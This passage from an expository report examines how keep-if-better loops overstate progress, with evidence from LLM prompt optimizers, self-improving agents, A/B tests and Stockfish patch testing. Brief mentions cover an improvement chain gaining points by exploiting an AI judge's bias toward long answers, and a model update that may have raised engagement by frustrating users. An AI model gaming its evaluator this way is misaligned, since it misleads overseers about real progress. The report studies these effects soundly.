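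A larger validation set did not clearly improve GEPA's instructions. In the runs with the one-sentence start, Hu and Tang gave GEPA the same number of evaluations with either validation set, so with the smaller set of 16 questions it could build a pool of 91 programs instead of 9. The extra search roughly made up for the noisier choices. Arnold and Beyer similarly found that trying more candidates often works better than measuring each one again. MIPROv2 chose from the same list of instructions with either validation set, and the larger set nearly doubled its true gain on TREC.

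Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times the noise model's estimate. The model's formula describes a single choice from a list of candidates, but GEPA had already used the same validation questions to build that list.

### Auditing a finished run

A team can audit its recorded progress by scoring the first and current versions on questions not used in the search. Hu and Tang compared audits of different sizes with the loop's own report in 151 runs with 16 selection questions. The last column gives the root-mean-square error, which combines bias and scatter.

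| Estimate of the gain | Extra evaluations | Average error (points) | Root-mean-square error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop's own report | 0 | +10.8 | 15.5 |
| Loop's report after shrinkage | 0 | +0.7 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 16 questions | 32 | 0.0 | 10.7 |
| Audit with 64 questions | 128 | 0.0 | 5.7 |
| Audit with 128 questions | 256 | −0.1 | 4.4 |

An audit with 64 questions removes the average bias and uses a tenth of the resources that the search does. But the average true gain in these runs was only 6.2 points, so with an error of 5.7 points, the audit can easily miss a real gain or show one that isn't there. Reducing the error to 2 points would take more than 400 questions, by a rough extrapolation from the table.

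Shrinkage also nearly removes the average bias without extra evaluations, but only because its errors offset each other across tasks. It corrects too much on TREC, where early gains are large and real, and too little on the other two tasks. The loop can estimate how much the candidates' individual errors vary, but not the error they all share from being scored on the same reused set.

When the selection set has 256 questions, a 64-question audit is less accurate than the loop's own report, with a root-mean-square error of 6.7 points compared with 4.7 for the report. The audit is unbiased, so it is still useful for averaging over many runs.

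In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) developed a more formal audit that also gives confidence intervals. Once the search is over, they fix a shortlist of candidates and repeatedly split a separate pool of questions in two. They use one part to weight the candidates and the other to score the weighted choice. They too found that the winner's score can overstate its performance, sometimes enough to change whether a tuned prompt seems better than the default. Because the audit takes place after the search, it doesn't help a loop decide which changes to accept.

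An audit with new questions can still be wrong if its grader shares the evaluator's bias. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, show that the audit then overstates the gain by the increase in bias multiplied by the fraction of that bias its grader shares. If a chain has gained 10 points by exploiting a judge's bias toward long answers, and the auditing judge shares 60% of that bias, the audit overstates the gain by 6 points. Hu and Tang mostly avoid this problem because they compare answers with known correct ones.

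Chen and colleagues also checked how often researchers run such audits. Of 90 studies that describe their systems as recursively self-improving, 60% tested the result on tasks not used for selection, and 22% audited at least two runs of the whole process. Only 11% reported selection scores and audit scores for the same rounds, which readers need in order to see overvaluation build up. These figures may be too high, because an AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that people also checked, 45% tested the result on such tasks and 14% audited at least two runs.

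### Why PACE's loops may have declined

Hu and Tang found no clear decline in their pre-registered keep-if-better runs, whereas ZayxShawn's smallest model lost 4.9 points. The two results may not conflict, since that loss has a p-value of about 0.11. If the decline is real, several differences in design could explain it:

- ZayxShawn's smallest model has 0.5 billion parameters, a third as many as Hu and Tang's smallest, and a weak model may be easier to disrupt.
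- A separate model proposed one edit per round. In most of Hu and Tang's runs, the model wrote four complete versions of its own instruction.
- ZayxShawn's models started with no large improvement available. On TREC, Hu and Tang's loops made large early gains that could outweigh later losses.
- ZayxShawn's models answered with some randomness. Hu and Tang's models always chose the most likely next word, and the loop stored each answer's score for the rest of the run.

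The last difference may matter most, because it could determine whether the incumbent keeps its lucky score. ZayxShawn used 40 questions, so a candidate must score at least 2.5 points higher to beat a stored score. The smallest model accepted about 21 changes per run, which would have raised a stored score by more than 50 points. The loop more likely drew new answers from the incumbent in each round and compared candidates with those. An incumbent could then lose its place because of one bad draw, and the losses could add up. Hu and Tang's loops with 16 questions accepted only about two changes per run.

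A model's answers can change between runs even when nobody adds randomness. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) ran an untrained model twice on the same 200 math problems, choosing the most likely word each time. It solved 9 problems only on the first run and 6 only on the second. The main cause was that the server processed many requests together, which slightly changes the calculations. In another test, sending requests one at a time reduced the number of changed results from 16 to 4. The models in this study learned by changing their weights, with no keep-if-better rule, so the result is evidence only about measurement noise. Still, it shows that an incumbent's score can change when it is rerun on the same questions.

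Xu and colleagues also found that a single check of this noise can mislead. One measure of newly solved problems gave a false rate of zero in a single comparison of two runs of the untrained model, but 5.8% over 110 such comparisons. A team that wants to know how much progress its loop would record by chance should therefore repeat the comparison several times.

### Loops that keep changes without a test

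Some self-improving systems keep every change, so they can't favor candidates that scored well because of noise, but they have no protection against harmful changes. In the earlier model, a chain that accepts everything changes by μ per proposal.

Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, studied web-browsing agents that write notes after each task and use them in later tasks, with no check on whether the notes help. With the tasks in their usual order, one such method raised the success rate on the WebArena benchmark by 1.5 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. When the researchers shuffled the tasks, the method lowered performance by 4.5%. The usual order starts with easier tasks, which may produce better notes. Some notes recommended actions that the agents could not perform, such as calling a programming interface from a browser.

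Note-taking agents' results also varied more between runs than those of agents without notes in 17 of 24 comparisons. This is weak evidence of a general increase, because each comparison rests on three runs and the two note-taking methods share a baseline. But it fits the idea that chance events early in a run affect what an agent records, and so what it does later.

In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested loops that rewrite an agent's harness (the prompts, tools and control code around a language model). When the loop had no tests to judge success and kept its latest harness, the average score on 89 computer tasks was 67.4%, compared with 68.2% for the original harness. GPT-5.4's score fell from 75.3% to 69.7%, though this could be noise, as there were only two runs per setting.

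When the loop could use the tasks' own tests to choose the best of five harnesses, the average rose from 67.6% to 69.7%. Wang and colleagues measured this gain on the same tasks that had guided the search, and it carried over to other tasks only to a limited extent. This agrees with Hu and Tang's finding that gains on reused questions overstate real progress.

Rewriting the harness helped much more in long games. When Wang and colleagues adapted the harness to each game in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, scores were 80% higher than with repeated attempts using a fixed harness and the same budget. They attribute the gain to unfamiliar rules, room for improvement and detailed feedback during play. Because each harness was adapted to a particular game, these results don't show that the new harnesses would work better elsewhere.

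## Field evidence from online A/B tests

Companies that run websites and apps apply much the same rule to their products. In an A/B test, a company shows the current version of a page to a random half of its users and a changed version to the other half, then compares a number such as purchases per user. If the changed version does clearly better, the company launches it to everyone, and it becomes the baseline for the next test. After a few years, the product is the result of many accepted changes.

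Each test measures the current version afresh, because users behave differently from month to month and an old score would make a poor comparison. The product is therefore a chain of fresh comparisons, although companies usually ask for more than a positive result. A common convention is to launch a change only if its gain is statistically significant at the 5% level, which means a measured gain of at least 1.96 standard errors. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the error in the measured gain, called e in the earlier model.)

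### Adding up the launches

Managers often judge a team by adding up the measured gains of everything it launched, but this total can be too high. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, gives the example of a change that truly raises sales by 5%, in a test so noisy that only a measured gain above 6% counts as significant. A company that requires a significant result will launch this change only when the test overstates its effect. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2025) point out in *Power Analysis is Essential* that the same thing happens whenever a test has less than a 50% chance of detecting the true effect.

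Lee and Shen (2018), in *Winner's Curse*, worked out the bias in such totals at Airbnb. Take a change with true effect Δ, standard error τ and launch threshold k, and let z = (k − Δ)/τ. If the company launches it, the average overstatement is

τ φ(z) / (1 − Φ(z))

This is the first section's calculation for a single candidate, with a higher threshold. The bias in the total is the sum of these terms over all launched changes. The table gives the values for k = 1.96. All are in standard errors except the chance of launch.

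| True effect | Chance of launch | Average overstatement if launched | Average overstatement per test run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | 2.34 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 17% | 1.49 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 52% | 0.77 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 85% | 0.27 | 0.23 |

The last column is the product of the two before it, τφ(z). Useless changes have the most exaggerated results, but few of them pass. Changes whose true effect lies near the threshold add the most to the bias in the total.

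The formula can't be applied directly because it needs the true effects, which are unknown. *On Post-selection Inference in A/B Testing* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) explains that Lee and Shen use the measured effects instead and work with the average per test run. The company adds up τφ(z) over all its tests, including the failed ones, and subtracts the result from the total. This corrects the total but not the estimate for any single change.

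The substitution introduces its own error because measured effects vary more than true ones. By direct calculation, the correction subtracts an average of 0.11 standard errors for each useless change tested, although the real bias is 0.06. For each change with a true effect of 2 standard errors, it subtracts an average of 0.28, although the real bias is 0.40. The corrected total will therefore be somewhat too low if most changes do nothing, and still too high if many effects lie near the threshold.

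### One experiment split in two

Deng and colleagues checked for selection bias without such a formula. They took 1,026 experiments that one product team at Microsoft had run and randomly split the users in each into two halves, which gave them two results per experiment. They selected the 168 experiments with a p-value below 0.1 in the first half, then looked up the second-half results for those experiments. These second results are unbiased because they played no part in the selection.

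Both helpful and harmful effects were smaller in the second half. Deng and colleagues plot the shrinkage as two curves, one for experiments with more than 20 million users and one for smaller experiments. Both curves are nearly flat around zero, so a small effect in the first half predicted almost nothing about the second. The largest effects were nearly the same in both halves, and effects shrank more in the smaller experiments.

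Luck could explain many of the 168 selections. If none of the 1,026 changes had any effect, about 103 would still have had a p-value below 0.1. The analysis exaggerates the problem for full-sized tests, because halving the number of users doubles the noise variance. An experiment with a reliability of 0.5 when all users are included has a reliability of 0.33 in each half.

The two halves ran at the same time on the same product, so users in both found the change equally new and saw the same other changes. The shrinkage must therefore come from selection.

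Because the largest effects held up so well, Deng and colleagues conclude that the distribution of true effects has heavier tails than a normal distribution, and that a company hardly needs to discount a breakthrough. If so, ordinary shrinkage would discount the largest effects too heavily, as it did in the simulations by Mudd and colleagues.

Splitting the data can also help a company choose its launch rule. The company can compare two rules by applying both to past experiments and comparing the total gains from the winners each rule picks. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025) shows that this comparison is badly biased when the same data is used to pick the winners and measure their gains, and that it is much better to pick winners with one part of the data and measure their gains with the rest.

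The earlier model (μ = −0.5, s = 1 and e = 3) shows why more experiments don't remove the bias. The keep-if-better rule had a recorded gain of 103 points per 100 proposals but a true loss of 9. The threshold of 4.5 had a much lower recorded total but a better true result, so a company that chose by recorded totals would pick the wrong rule, however many experiments it had. If it used half of each experiment to decide and the other half to measure, it would estimate about −14 for the keep-if-better rule. This is slightly too low, because decisions based on half the data are worse, but it is much closer than +103 to the true value of −9. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* likewise reports a small negative bias, which is easy to reduce in practice.

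### Amazon's launches in 2023

Kessler, in *Overcoming the Winner's Curse*, estimated the size of the overstatement in the A/B tests that Amazon ran in 2023. Kessler applied the shrinkage formula from the first section to every feature that met a standard launch criterion on a measure of user engagement, using a mean and variance of true effects estimated from the tests themselves, and added up the results for 12 product groups. The table shows some of these results, with the plain sum for the whole company set to 100.

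| Product group | Plain sum | Bayesian estimate | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0 | 0.6 | 20% |
| 7 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 58% |
| 8 | 7.8 | 2.7 | 35% |
| 12 | 32.4 | 13.0 | 40% |
| All twelve | 100 | 41.3 | 41% |

By this estimate, nearly 60% of the recorded progress was luck. The usual 95% interval for the plain sum, 97 to 103, doesn't reflect this problem because it accounts for the random error in each test but not for the bias from selecting tests by their results.

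The bias also differs between groups, which matters if managers use these totals to decide where to put people and money. Group 8's total is slightly higher than group 7's before correction, but after correction group 7's is more than 50% higher. The formula shrinks noisy results more, so group 8's tests were probably noisier.

The 41% estimate depends on a normal prior. In Kessler's simulations, which used the noise levels of real Amazon tests, a wrong prior could make the Bayesian total too high or too low. That total was still less biased than the plain sum unless the prior understated the variance of true effects by more than a factor of four. Because the Microsoft data have heavy tails, the real share could well differ from 41%, but the plain sum would be roughly right only if the prior were very poor.

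### Eight large replications

Many companies copy design changes that worked elsewhere. *Trustworthy A/B Patterns and the Winner's Curse* (Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues, 2026) reports eight tests of four popular changes, with a median of 2.4 million users per test. The changes were rounded buttons, faster pages, a less visible coupon-code field, and a "sticky" purchase button that stays on screen as the user scrolls.

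All eight estimates were much smaller than the earlier claims. Two were statistically significant in the expected direction, one was significant in the opposite direction, and five were not significant. If none of the changes had an effect, two or more of the eight tests would be significant in the expected direction only about 2% of the time, so at least one of those two effects is probably real.

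Biswas, Abell and Chacko reported in 2023 that rounding the corners of square buttons raised clicks by 55%. In *Trustworthy A/B Patterns*, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2026) compare this result with four large tests. The first three measured clicks, and the last measured how many users added something to their cart.

| Test | Users | Change | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original field study | 919 | +55% | 0.037 |
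| SeaWorld Orlando | 2.9 million | +0.16% | 0.20 |
| Obs-BYGG (Norway) | 2.3 million | +0.29% | 0.60 |
| Obs (Norway) | 2.0 million | +0.73% | 0.09 |
| Metro (Russia) | 7.4 million | −0.07% | 0.83 |

The original study's small size explains much of the difference. About 7% of users clicked the square button, and with only 919 users, a measured increase had to reach about 50% to be significant. If the true increase was half a percent, a significant result would have overstated it about a hundredfold.

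Earlier work also reported impressive results for changes to the coupon field. In their list of earlier claims, Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer (2025) cite an experiment that found a gain of 2.8% from making the field less prominent and 7.8% from removing it. GoodUI's *Pattern #1*, a public record of such tests, includes results from the same two Norwegian shops, which removed a small "use discount code" link from their checkout. Across about 323,000 desktop and mobile visitors, purchases rose by roughly 0.5%, with a 95% interval from −0.3% to +1.2%.

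That is well below either claim, but the comparison isn't exact. The 2.8% was for revenue, not purchases. Kohavi, Linowski and Vermeer also noted, when they announced the test in *A/B Testing Throwdown* (2024), that the shops' link was already hard to notice, so removing it was a smaller change than removing a large empty box that prompts shoppers to go and look for a code.

The list also includes claims that sticky buttons increase purchases by 3.6%, based on 14 tests, and that each tenth of a second of delay reduces revenue by 0.6%. At Microsoft's search engine Bing, a tenth of a second was worth $18 million a year in 2017, according to *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (2020). Even the large replications could not test claims about revenue properly, because revenue varies so much between users that 2.4 million users were too few. The researchers used clicks and items added to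 carts instead.

Noise is a much bigger problem for smaller sites. With 7.4 million users, the Metro test had an 80% chance of detecting a 1% increase in the share of users who added something to their cart. The smallest detectable effect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of users, so a similar shop with 100,000 users could reliably detect only increases of about 9% or more. If most real effects are below 1%, nearly all the large wins such a shop records are noise.

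These tests support only limited inferences about ordinary launches because they aren't typical. Kohavi and colleagues chose changes with strong published claims, and chose the rounded buttons partly because they doubted the result. A change may also work on one site and not on another, so a smaller effect elsewhere doesn't prove that the first result was wrong. Kohavi and colleagues accept this possibility but think it more likely that small tests overstated the effects. That seems clearly right for the rounded buttons, but differences between sites are a more serious possibility for sticky buttons, where the earlier tests had 3 million users in all.

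### Fading novelty and overlapping changes

A company can measure its total progress directly with a holdout, a small group of users who receive none of the changes. Split's *Experiment results put together are a lot more than my actual growth* recommends keeping 5 or 10% of users out of all experiments each quarter, then comparing them with everyone else at the end. This is the side-by-side measurement of the first and last versions described earlier, done with live users.

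A 5% holdout measures the combined effect of ten launches more precisely than the sum of their separate test results, and it is free of selection bias. Its standard error is about 2.3 times that of a single test that splits the same users evenly, while adding up ten such tests multiplies the standard error by about 3.2. However, the company must maintain the old version for the holdout users and withhold its improvements from them. Giorgio Martini, a former manager at LinkedIn, warns that holdouts require a scale and maturity that many organizations don't have.

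The summed gains often look implausibly large compared with a holdout or the company's actual growth. The winner's curse accounts for only part of this gap, because some of it would exist even if every test had been perfectly accurate.

One reason is that novelty fades. Suppose users click on a redesigned menu because it looks different, and clicks rise by 3% during a two-week test. Six months later the menu is familiar and the gain is 1%. The test correctly measured the effect during those two weeks, but the company counted it as permanent. The effects of some other changes grow over time, because users need time to learn them.

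Interaction between changes is another. Suppose a larger purchase button and a shorter checkout form would each raise sales by 2% alone but by only 3% together, because both win over the same hesitant shoppers. If the company tests them on separate groups of users, so that nobody sees both, each test measures 2% and the gains add up to 4%. Kessler names interaction as a limitation of the Amazon estimate, which simply adds the effects of separate features. The sum is right if the company tests the second change after launching the first, because the second test then measures a gain of only about 1%. It is also about right if both tests run on all users at once. Half the users in each test then also see the other change, so each test measures about 1.5%. (The changes can also help each other, in which case the sum from separate groups is too low.)

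A holdout alone shows only the total shortfall, so separating these causes takes other measurements. Suppose a company tests each change on a separate group of users, and the measured effects of the changes it launches add up to 10%. Split experiments suggest that the true effects during the tests added up to 6%. When the company keeps the same tests running for half a year, the effects add up to 5%, and a holdout then shows a total of 4%. Of the 6 missing points, selection accounts for 4, fading novelty for 1 and interaction between the changes for 1.

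### Whether the products got worse

None of these studies found a product that declined. For all 12 Amazon groups, the 95% interval for the corrected estimate is entirely above zero. In the Microsoft data, many effects shrank, but the largest helpful ones remained.

The launch threshold is a likely reason. In the model with μ = −0.5, s = 1 and e = 3, a company that launches only significant gains accepts about 2 of every 100 changes. Those changes have a measured gain of about 15 points in total and a true gain of about 0.6. The same proposals and noise made the product worse under the keep-if-better rule, but here it improves slightly on average, even though the company overstates its progress more than twentyfold. A large overstatement is therefore poor evidence that the product got worse.

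A company loses this protection if it launches changes whose tests showed no clear gain, or copies a change without testing it. One of the eight replications found a significant effect in the wrong direction, so a site that had copied that change untested would have worsened the metric it wanted to improve.

All these methods also treat the company's chosen metric as the true value. If a change raises engagement by frustrating people so that they click more, the gain will appear in both halves of a split experiment and in a holdout that measures engagement. OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which did well in an A/B test before the company withdrew it, may be an example.

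## Field evidence from the chess engine Stockfish

Stockfish is a free chess program that volunteers have improved through thousands of small changes, called patches. A programmer proposes a patch, volunteers' computers play the patched engine against the current one, and the patch goes in if the results are good enough. Both engines play new games in every test, so each comparison uses fresh data. For version 15, the Stockfish team tested nearly 13,000 patches and kept 200. Volunteers' computers played roughly a billion games in a year. The test results are public, so anyone can compare the recorded gains with later measurements.

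### Elo and the sequential test

Chess players measure strength in Elo points. If one engine is d points stronger than another, its expected score per game is 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)), counting a draw as half a win. An advantage of 100 points gives 64%, and an advantage of one point gives 50.14%. Over 10,000 games, a one-point Elo advantage adds about 14 to the total score, while luck typically changes the total by about 25. Most patches add about one Elo point at best, so the tests need many games.

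Fishtest, the project's testing system, uses a sequential probability ratio test to accept or reject each patch. The team chooses a lower and an upper bound for the patch's effect. As results come in, Fishtest calculates the ratio of their probability if the effect equals the upper bound to their probability if it equals the lower bound. The patch passes when the natural logarithm of this ratio reaches 2.94, which means the results are about 19 times as probable under the upper bound as under the lower. It fails at −2.94. Like the tests by betting described earlier, this test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough, so bad patches usually fail quickly.

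Stockfish's *Fishtest Mathematics* explains that Fishtest scores games in pairs, with five possible results, from two losses to two wins. Scoring pairs takes far fewer games than treating each game separately.

Stockfish's *Contributor Guidelines* require patches to pass two stages of testing. Each engine has 10 seconds per game plus 0.1 seconds per move in the first stage, and 60 seconds plus 0.6 seconds per move in the second. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260218-0454* (2026) lists test bounds of 0 to 2 for the short games and 0.5 to 2.5 for the long ones. A patch that only simplifies the code doesn't have to make the engine stronger, so it gets non-regression bounds of −1.75 to 0.25 at both stages, as listed in Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260824-1629* (2026).

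These bounds are in normalized Elo, which divides an engine's advantage by the variability of the results so that the length of a test doesn't depend on how many games end in draws. One result in the Open Chess forum's *Stockfish* thread, which collects the notes attached to accepted patches, was 1.26 ordinary Elo points, or 2.44 normalized points. A normalized point is therefore worth about half an ordinary point under current test conditions.

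### The chance of passing

If θ is a patch's true effect, m the midpoint of the bounds, δ the distance between them and b = 2.94, the chance of passing is approximately

1/(1 + exp(−2b(θ − m)/δ))

The table assumes that a patch has the same effect in short and long games. Effects are in normalized Elo.

| True effect | Short games, 0 to 2 | Long games, 0.5 to 2.5 | Both stages | One non-regression test | Both non-regression tests |
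|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.0002% | 32% | 11% |
| −0.5 | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.003% | 68% | 46% |
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 90% | 81% |
| +1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 99% | 99% |
| +2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | 99.97% | 99.9% |

A worthless patch passes both ordinary stages about once in 1,700 attempts. If all 13,000 changes tested for version 15 had been worthless, about eight would have passed.

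This calculation doesn't cover a programmer who keeps submitting small variations of a failed idea until one passes. The guidelines limit one form of this, in which programmers combine failed patches that scored well and test them again. They may combine only two at a time, and each patch must be trivial.

### Why a passing patch looks too good

To pass, a patch needs a measured gain above the midpoint of the bounds, and the margin has to be larger if it has played fewer games. By a rough calculation, the measured gain when it passes, in normalized Elo, is the midpoint plus about 177,000 divided by the number of games. The four tests below all used bounds of 0.5 to 2.5, and their gains are given in ordinary Elo.

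| Test in 2025 | Games | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned settings, first version | 12,800 | +6.7 |
| Tuned settings, one unrelated change removed | 25,584 | +3.7 |
| A change to how deeply the engine searches some moves | 111,706 | +1.3 |
| A change to a penalty in the search | 177,720 | +1.2 |

A patch that passes after 12,800 games always shows a gain of about this size, whatever its true effect. *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, a guide for engine programmers, notes that the test shows only which bound is closer to the truth, not the exact difference between two engines.

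Fishtest corrects its published estimates for early stopping. In the forum thread *Stockfish patches* (2019), Michel Van den Bergh, one of Fishtest's developers, explains that the corrected estimates are right on average across all patches but too high for those that pass. Correcting that bias requires a prior for the patches' true effects, and Van den Bergh gives one that the developers had fitted to about 6,000 patches. Its mean was −1.0 ordinary Elo points and its standard deviation was 1.1, so the average proposed patch made the engine worse.

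With this prior, we can apply the shrinkage formula to the penalty change in the last row. That patch passed the short games with a measured gain of 3.4 points and a standard error of about 1 point, so the reliability was 0.55 and the expected true gain was 1.4 points. In the long games that followed, the measured gain was 1.2 points. One case of close agreement proves little, especially since the patch also had to do well in the long games to appear in the list, but the first estimate was clearly too high.

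### Adding up the patches

In the same thread, Uri Blass compared the published estimates with the engine's measured progress. Blass added up the estimates from long games for every patch accepted in December 2018 and January 2019, counting a patch without an estimate as zero. The sums were 21.2 points for December and 21.0 for January, about 42 in total.

The project also runs regression tests, in which the current engine plays an old release. In late June 2019, the engine measured 22.8 points ahead of version 10 over 40,000 games, with a 95% margin of 1.8 points. This seven-month gain was little more than half the sum of the estimates for the first two months. If the estimates had continued at the same rate, they would have added up to nearly 150 points over the seven months.

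Selection explains part of the gap. Blass suspected that patches also interact, as changes do in A/B tests, because programmers test several against the same version of the engine and the team then accepts them together. Simplifications that slightly weaken the engine would also widen the gap. The tally is informal, covers only two months, and can't separate these causes.

Blass wanted the team to play 40,000 more games after accepting each patch, which would give an unbiased estimate of its gain with a margin of error of about 2 points. Van den Bergh replied that measuring patches accurately was never the purpose of Fishtest, and that the same games could be used to test more patches or detect smaller gains. This seems right if the aim is a stronger engine. The margin of error would also be larger than most of the gains being measured. A regression test of the same size checks dozens of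 patches at once.

### Small losses that add up

Non-regression bounds are deliberately loose enough to accept some patches that weaken the engine. In April 2025, a patch that removed part of the engine's move history passed the long-game test after 485,004 games, with 253 more losses than wins, a measured effect of −0.18 ordinary Elo points. The team accepted it because it simplified the code and any loss of strength was probably tiny.

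Suppose programmers proposed 100 simplifications that each truly weakened the engine by 0.5 normalized points. About 46 would pass both stages, and together they would weaken it by about 11 ordinary points. Each one would meet the standard, as in the bio-creep that Feng and colleagues describe for medical software. This example is pessimistic, because many simplifications do no harm and some help. The units matter because a simplification that weakens the engine by 0.5 ordinary points passes a single test only about a third of the time, compared with 68% for a loss of 0.5 normalized points.

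Ordinary patches have also weakened the engine. With version 11, the Stockfish team announced new bounds that would give real improvements a better chance of passing. At the end of January 2020, a regression test showed that recent development had made the engine weaker. According to Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20200131-1848* (2020), the team then tested removing five recent patches, one at a time and all together. Every removal passed a non-regression test. With all five patches removed, the engine won 1,079 of 7,829 games and lost 964, a lead of about 5 Elo points. The team removed all five and decided to make the bounds stricter.

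A reply in the thread *Stockfish Reverts 5 Recent Patches* (Deberger, 2020) points out that the five patches had originally passed as improvements. Another programmer in the thread, lucasart, blamed repeated attempts to get changes through and short-game test bounds that filtered out almost nothing. The team removed two more patches over the following days.

The loss was probably real, but 5 points is likely an overestimate. A test that passes after so few games always shows a large gain, and the team looked for harmful patches because one regression test had gone badly. A second regression test, run after the removal, was neutral, but part of that recovery could be regression to the mean. Still, this is probably a case of the decline derived earlier, which occurs even though every accepted change shows a gain.

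People can also misapply the rule. According to Next Chess Move, the team removed a patch in May 2026 after discovering that its two passing results came from different versions of the code. The version added to the engine had failed the short-game test.

### Measured progress

The clearest evidence of real progress comes from matches between whole versions. The team reports gains of up to 50 points for Stockfish 16 over 15, 46 for 17 over 16, 46 for 18 over 17, and 44 for 19 over 18. These matches avoid most of the selection bias in the patch estimates.

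Next Chess Move, an independent site, plays each new build of Stockfish 20,000 times against version 15. It found a build from September 2025 to be 106.1 Elo points ahead, with a margin of error of 2.1 (Next Chess Move, 2025). The most recent release before that build was Stockfish 17.1, with an announced gain of up to 20 points over version 17. The announced gains from version 15 to 17.1 add up to 116 points, only slightly more than the independent result. Some difference is expected, because "up to" refers to the most favorable conditions, and Elo differences depend on the openings and the time allowed. A build from a year later was 131 points ahead after its first 500 games, but with a margin of error of 13 (Next Chess Move, *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504*, 2026).

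Even 20,000 games are too few to judge one patch, because the difference between two such results has a margin of error of about 3 points, which is more than most patches gain. Chance variation can therefore easily look like a pattern. Pollock (2020), in *Stockfish developmental progess on pause?*, noticed that 15 builds in a row had scored below 365 points against version 7, although 10 of the previous 14 had scored above it. Pollock wondered whether the cause was a bug or chance. Someone replied that the cause was the old opponent, which had become too weak to give reliable results. The site has since moved to stronger opponents, and later releases kept improving.

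Stockfish 15 was 36 Elo points stronger than version 14, or about 0.18 points for each of the 200 changes the team kept. A patch that gained so little would rarely pass the ordinary tests, so the average probably combines larger gains with simplifications that gained nothing or lost a little. Overlap between the gains of different patches would also lower the average.

### Why the engine keeps improving

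We can use Van den Bergh's prior to estimate what a plain keep-if-better rule would have done with the same proposals. About 18% of these proposals were real improvements. The table uses the earlier drift formula and today's bounds, and assumes that the mix of proposals stays the same. All figures are rough.

| Rule, for 100 proposals | Games per proposal | Changes accepted | True change (ordinary Elo) |
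|---|---|---|---|
| Keep if better | 1,000 | 43 | −35 |
| Keep if better | 30,000 | 25 | 0 |
| Keep if better | 100,000 | 21 | +7 |
| Both Fishtest stages | about 100,000 on average | 5 | +6 |

With 1,000 games per comparison, the engine would get much weaker, even though the measured gains of the accepted patches would add up to about 180 points. Under the condition for decline derived earlier, a team using this rule would need about 30,000 games per proposal just to break even. It would need more if proposals have become worse since Van den Bergh's estimate, which seems likely because the Stockfish team kept only 1.5% of the changes it tested for version 15.

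The last two rows suggest that the large number of games matters more for progress than the strict threshold. With the same number of games, the plain rule would gain about as much as Fishtest but accept four times as many patches. The stricter test suits this project because someone has to maintain the code that each accepted patch adds. The guidelines list avoiding unnecessary complexity as one reason for the stricter test. Strict bounds also protect the engine when proposals are worse than expected.

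More games help only if the score measures the right thing. Here it nearly does, because the engine's purpose is to play chess well and the tests are chess games. The remaining bias comes from the test conditions. The engine plays fast games against an almost identical opponent, while users may let it think for hours, and a patch that helps in ten-second games may do nothing in longer ones. The second stage partly guards against this. Tournaments against other engines provide a further check, and Stockfish has repeatedly won the main league of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

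The project also has aims that Elo doesn't measure. In August 2026 it used non-regression bounds to test a patch that made the engine better at finding forced checkmates. Next Chess Move records that the patch passed the long games with 16 more losses than wins out of 253,488. The team judged the patch's benefit separately and used the games only to check that any loss of playing strength was small.

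## Two case reports from AI development

Stockfish's volunteers play tens of thousands of games before they keep a patch. In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released *autoresearch*, a much simpler loop that tests each change once. An AI agent edits the program that trains a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improved, and starts again (Karpathy, 2026). It runs about 100 experiments a night.

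The score is the validation loss in bits per byte, which measures how well the model predicts text it hasn't trained on. Lower is better. In one session that *Karpathy Autoresearch Explained* describes, the agent ran 126 experiments and reduced the loss from 0.9979 to 0.9697. In another session with the same starting loss, it reached 0.9773 after 89 experiments.

### An improvement that only changed the random seed

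The plot that Karpathy published with the release comes from an earlier run. Garry's List reproduces the plot, which shows 83 experiments and 15 kept changes. In a discussion thread that simonpure started, a commenter noticed that the last kept change was "random seed 42 -> 137".

A random seed is the number a program uses to generate its random choices, such as a model's starting weights. Changing it doesn't make the training method better or worse. If a version's true value is its average result over all seeds, this edit had a true gain of zero, so all of its measured gain was luck.

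According to the steps in *Autoresearch*, a guide to the code, the loop trains only the candidate in each cycle, so the incumbent keeps its old score. The new seed did not make the training method worse, but its lucky score made later improvements less likely to be accepted. Suppose the score was one standard deviation too good and any edit to the program removes this luck. An edit with a true gain of half a standard deviation would then pass 31% of the time, compared with 69% if the incumbent's score were accurate.

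Karpathy discovered the problem by trying seed 137 again in the 126-experiment session, where it didn't help. Another change from the earlier run, a 5% warm-up, which gradually increases the size of the training steps at the start, didn't help either. adlrocha's *Auto-research* quotes Karpathy's comment that "These things are fragile."

The warm-up is a less clear case than the seed because it can have a real effect. The first improvement may have been luck, or the warm-up may have helped only in combination with the earlier run's other settings. A small real gain can also fail to show up in a single noisy retest.

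### Why most of the recorded gain is probably real

Luck can't easily explain the whole drop from 0.9979 to 0.9697. With stored scores, the final version's expected overvaluation is at most the expected largest of 127 errors, which is about 2.6 standard deviations if the errors are independent and equally noisy. For luck alone to produce the drop, the standard deviation between seeds would have to be about 1.1% of the loss. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* uses an acceptance margin that implies a standard deviation of only about 0.04% in a similar training task. Five-minute runs may well be noisier, but probably not 27 times noisier.

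The number of kept changes in the earlier run also suggests real progress. If all the versions had been equally good, 83 experiments would have produced about 4 kept changes, not 15. Noise probably explains some of the small steps in such a run, but not most of its progress.

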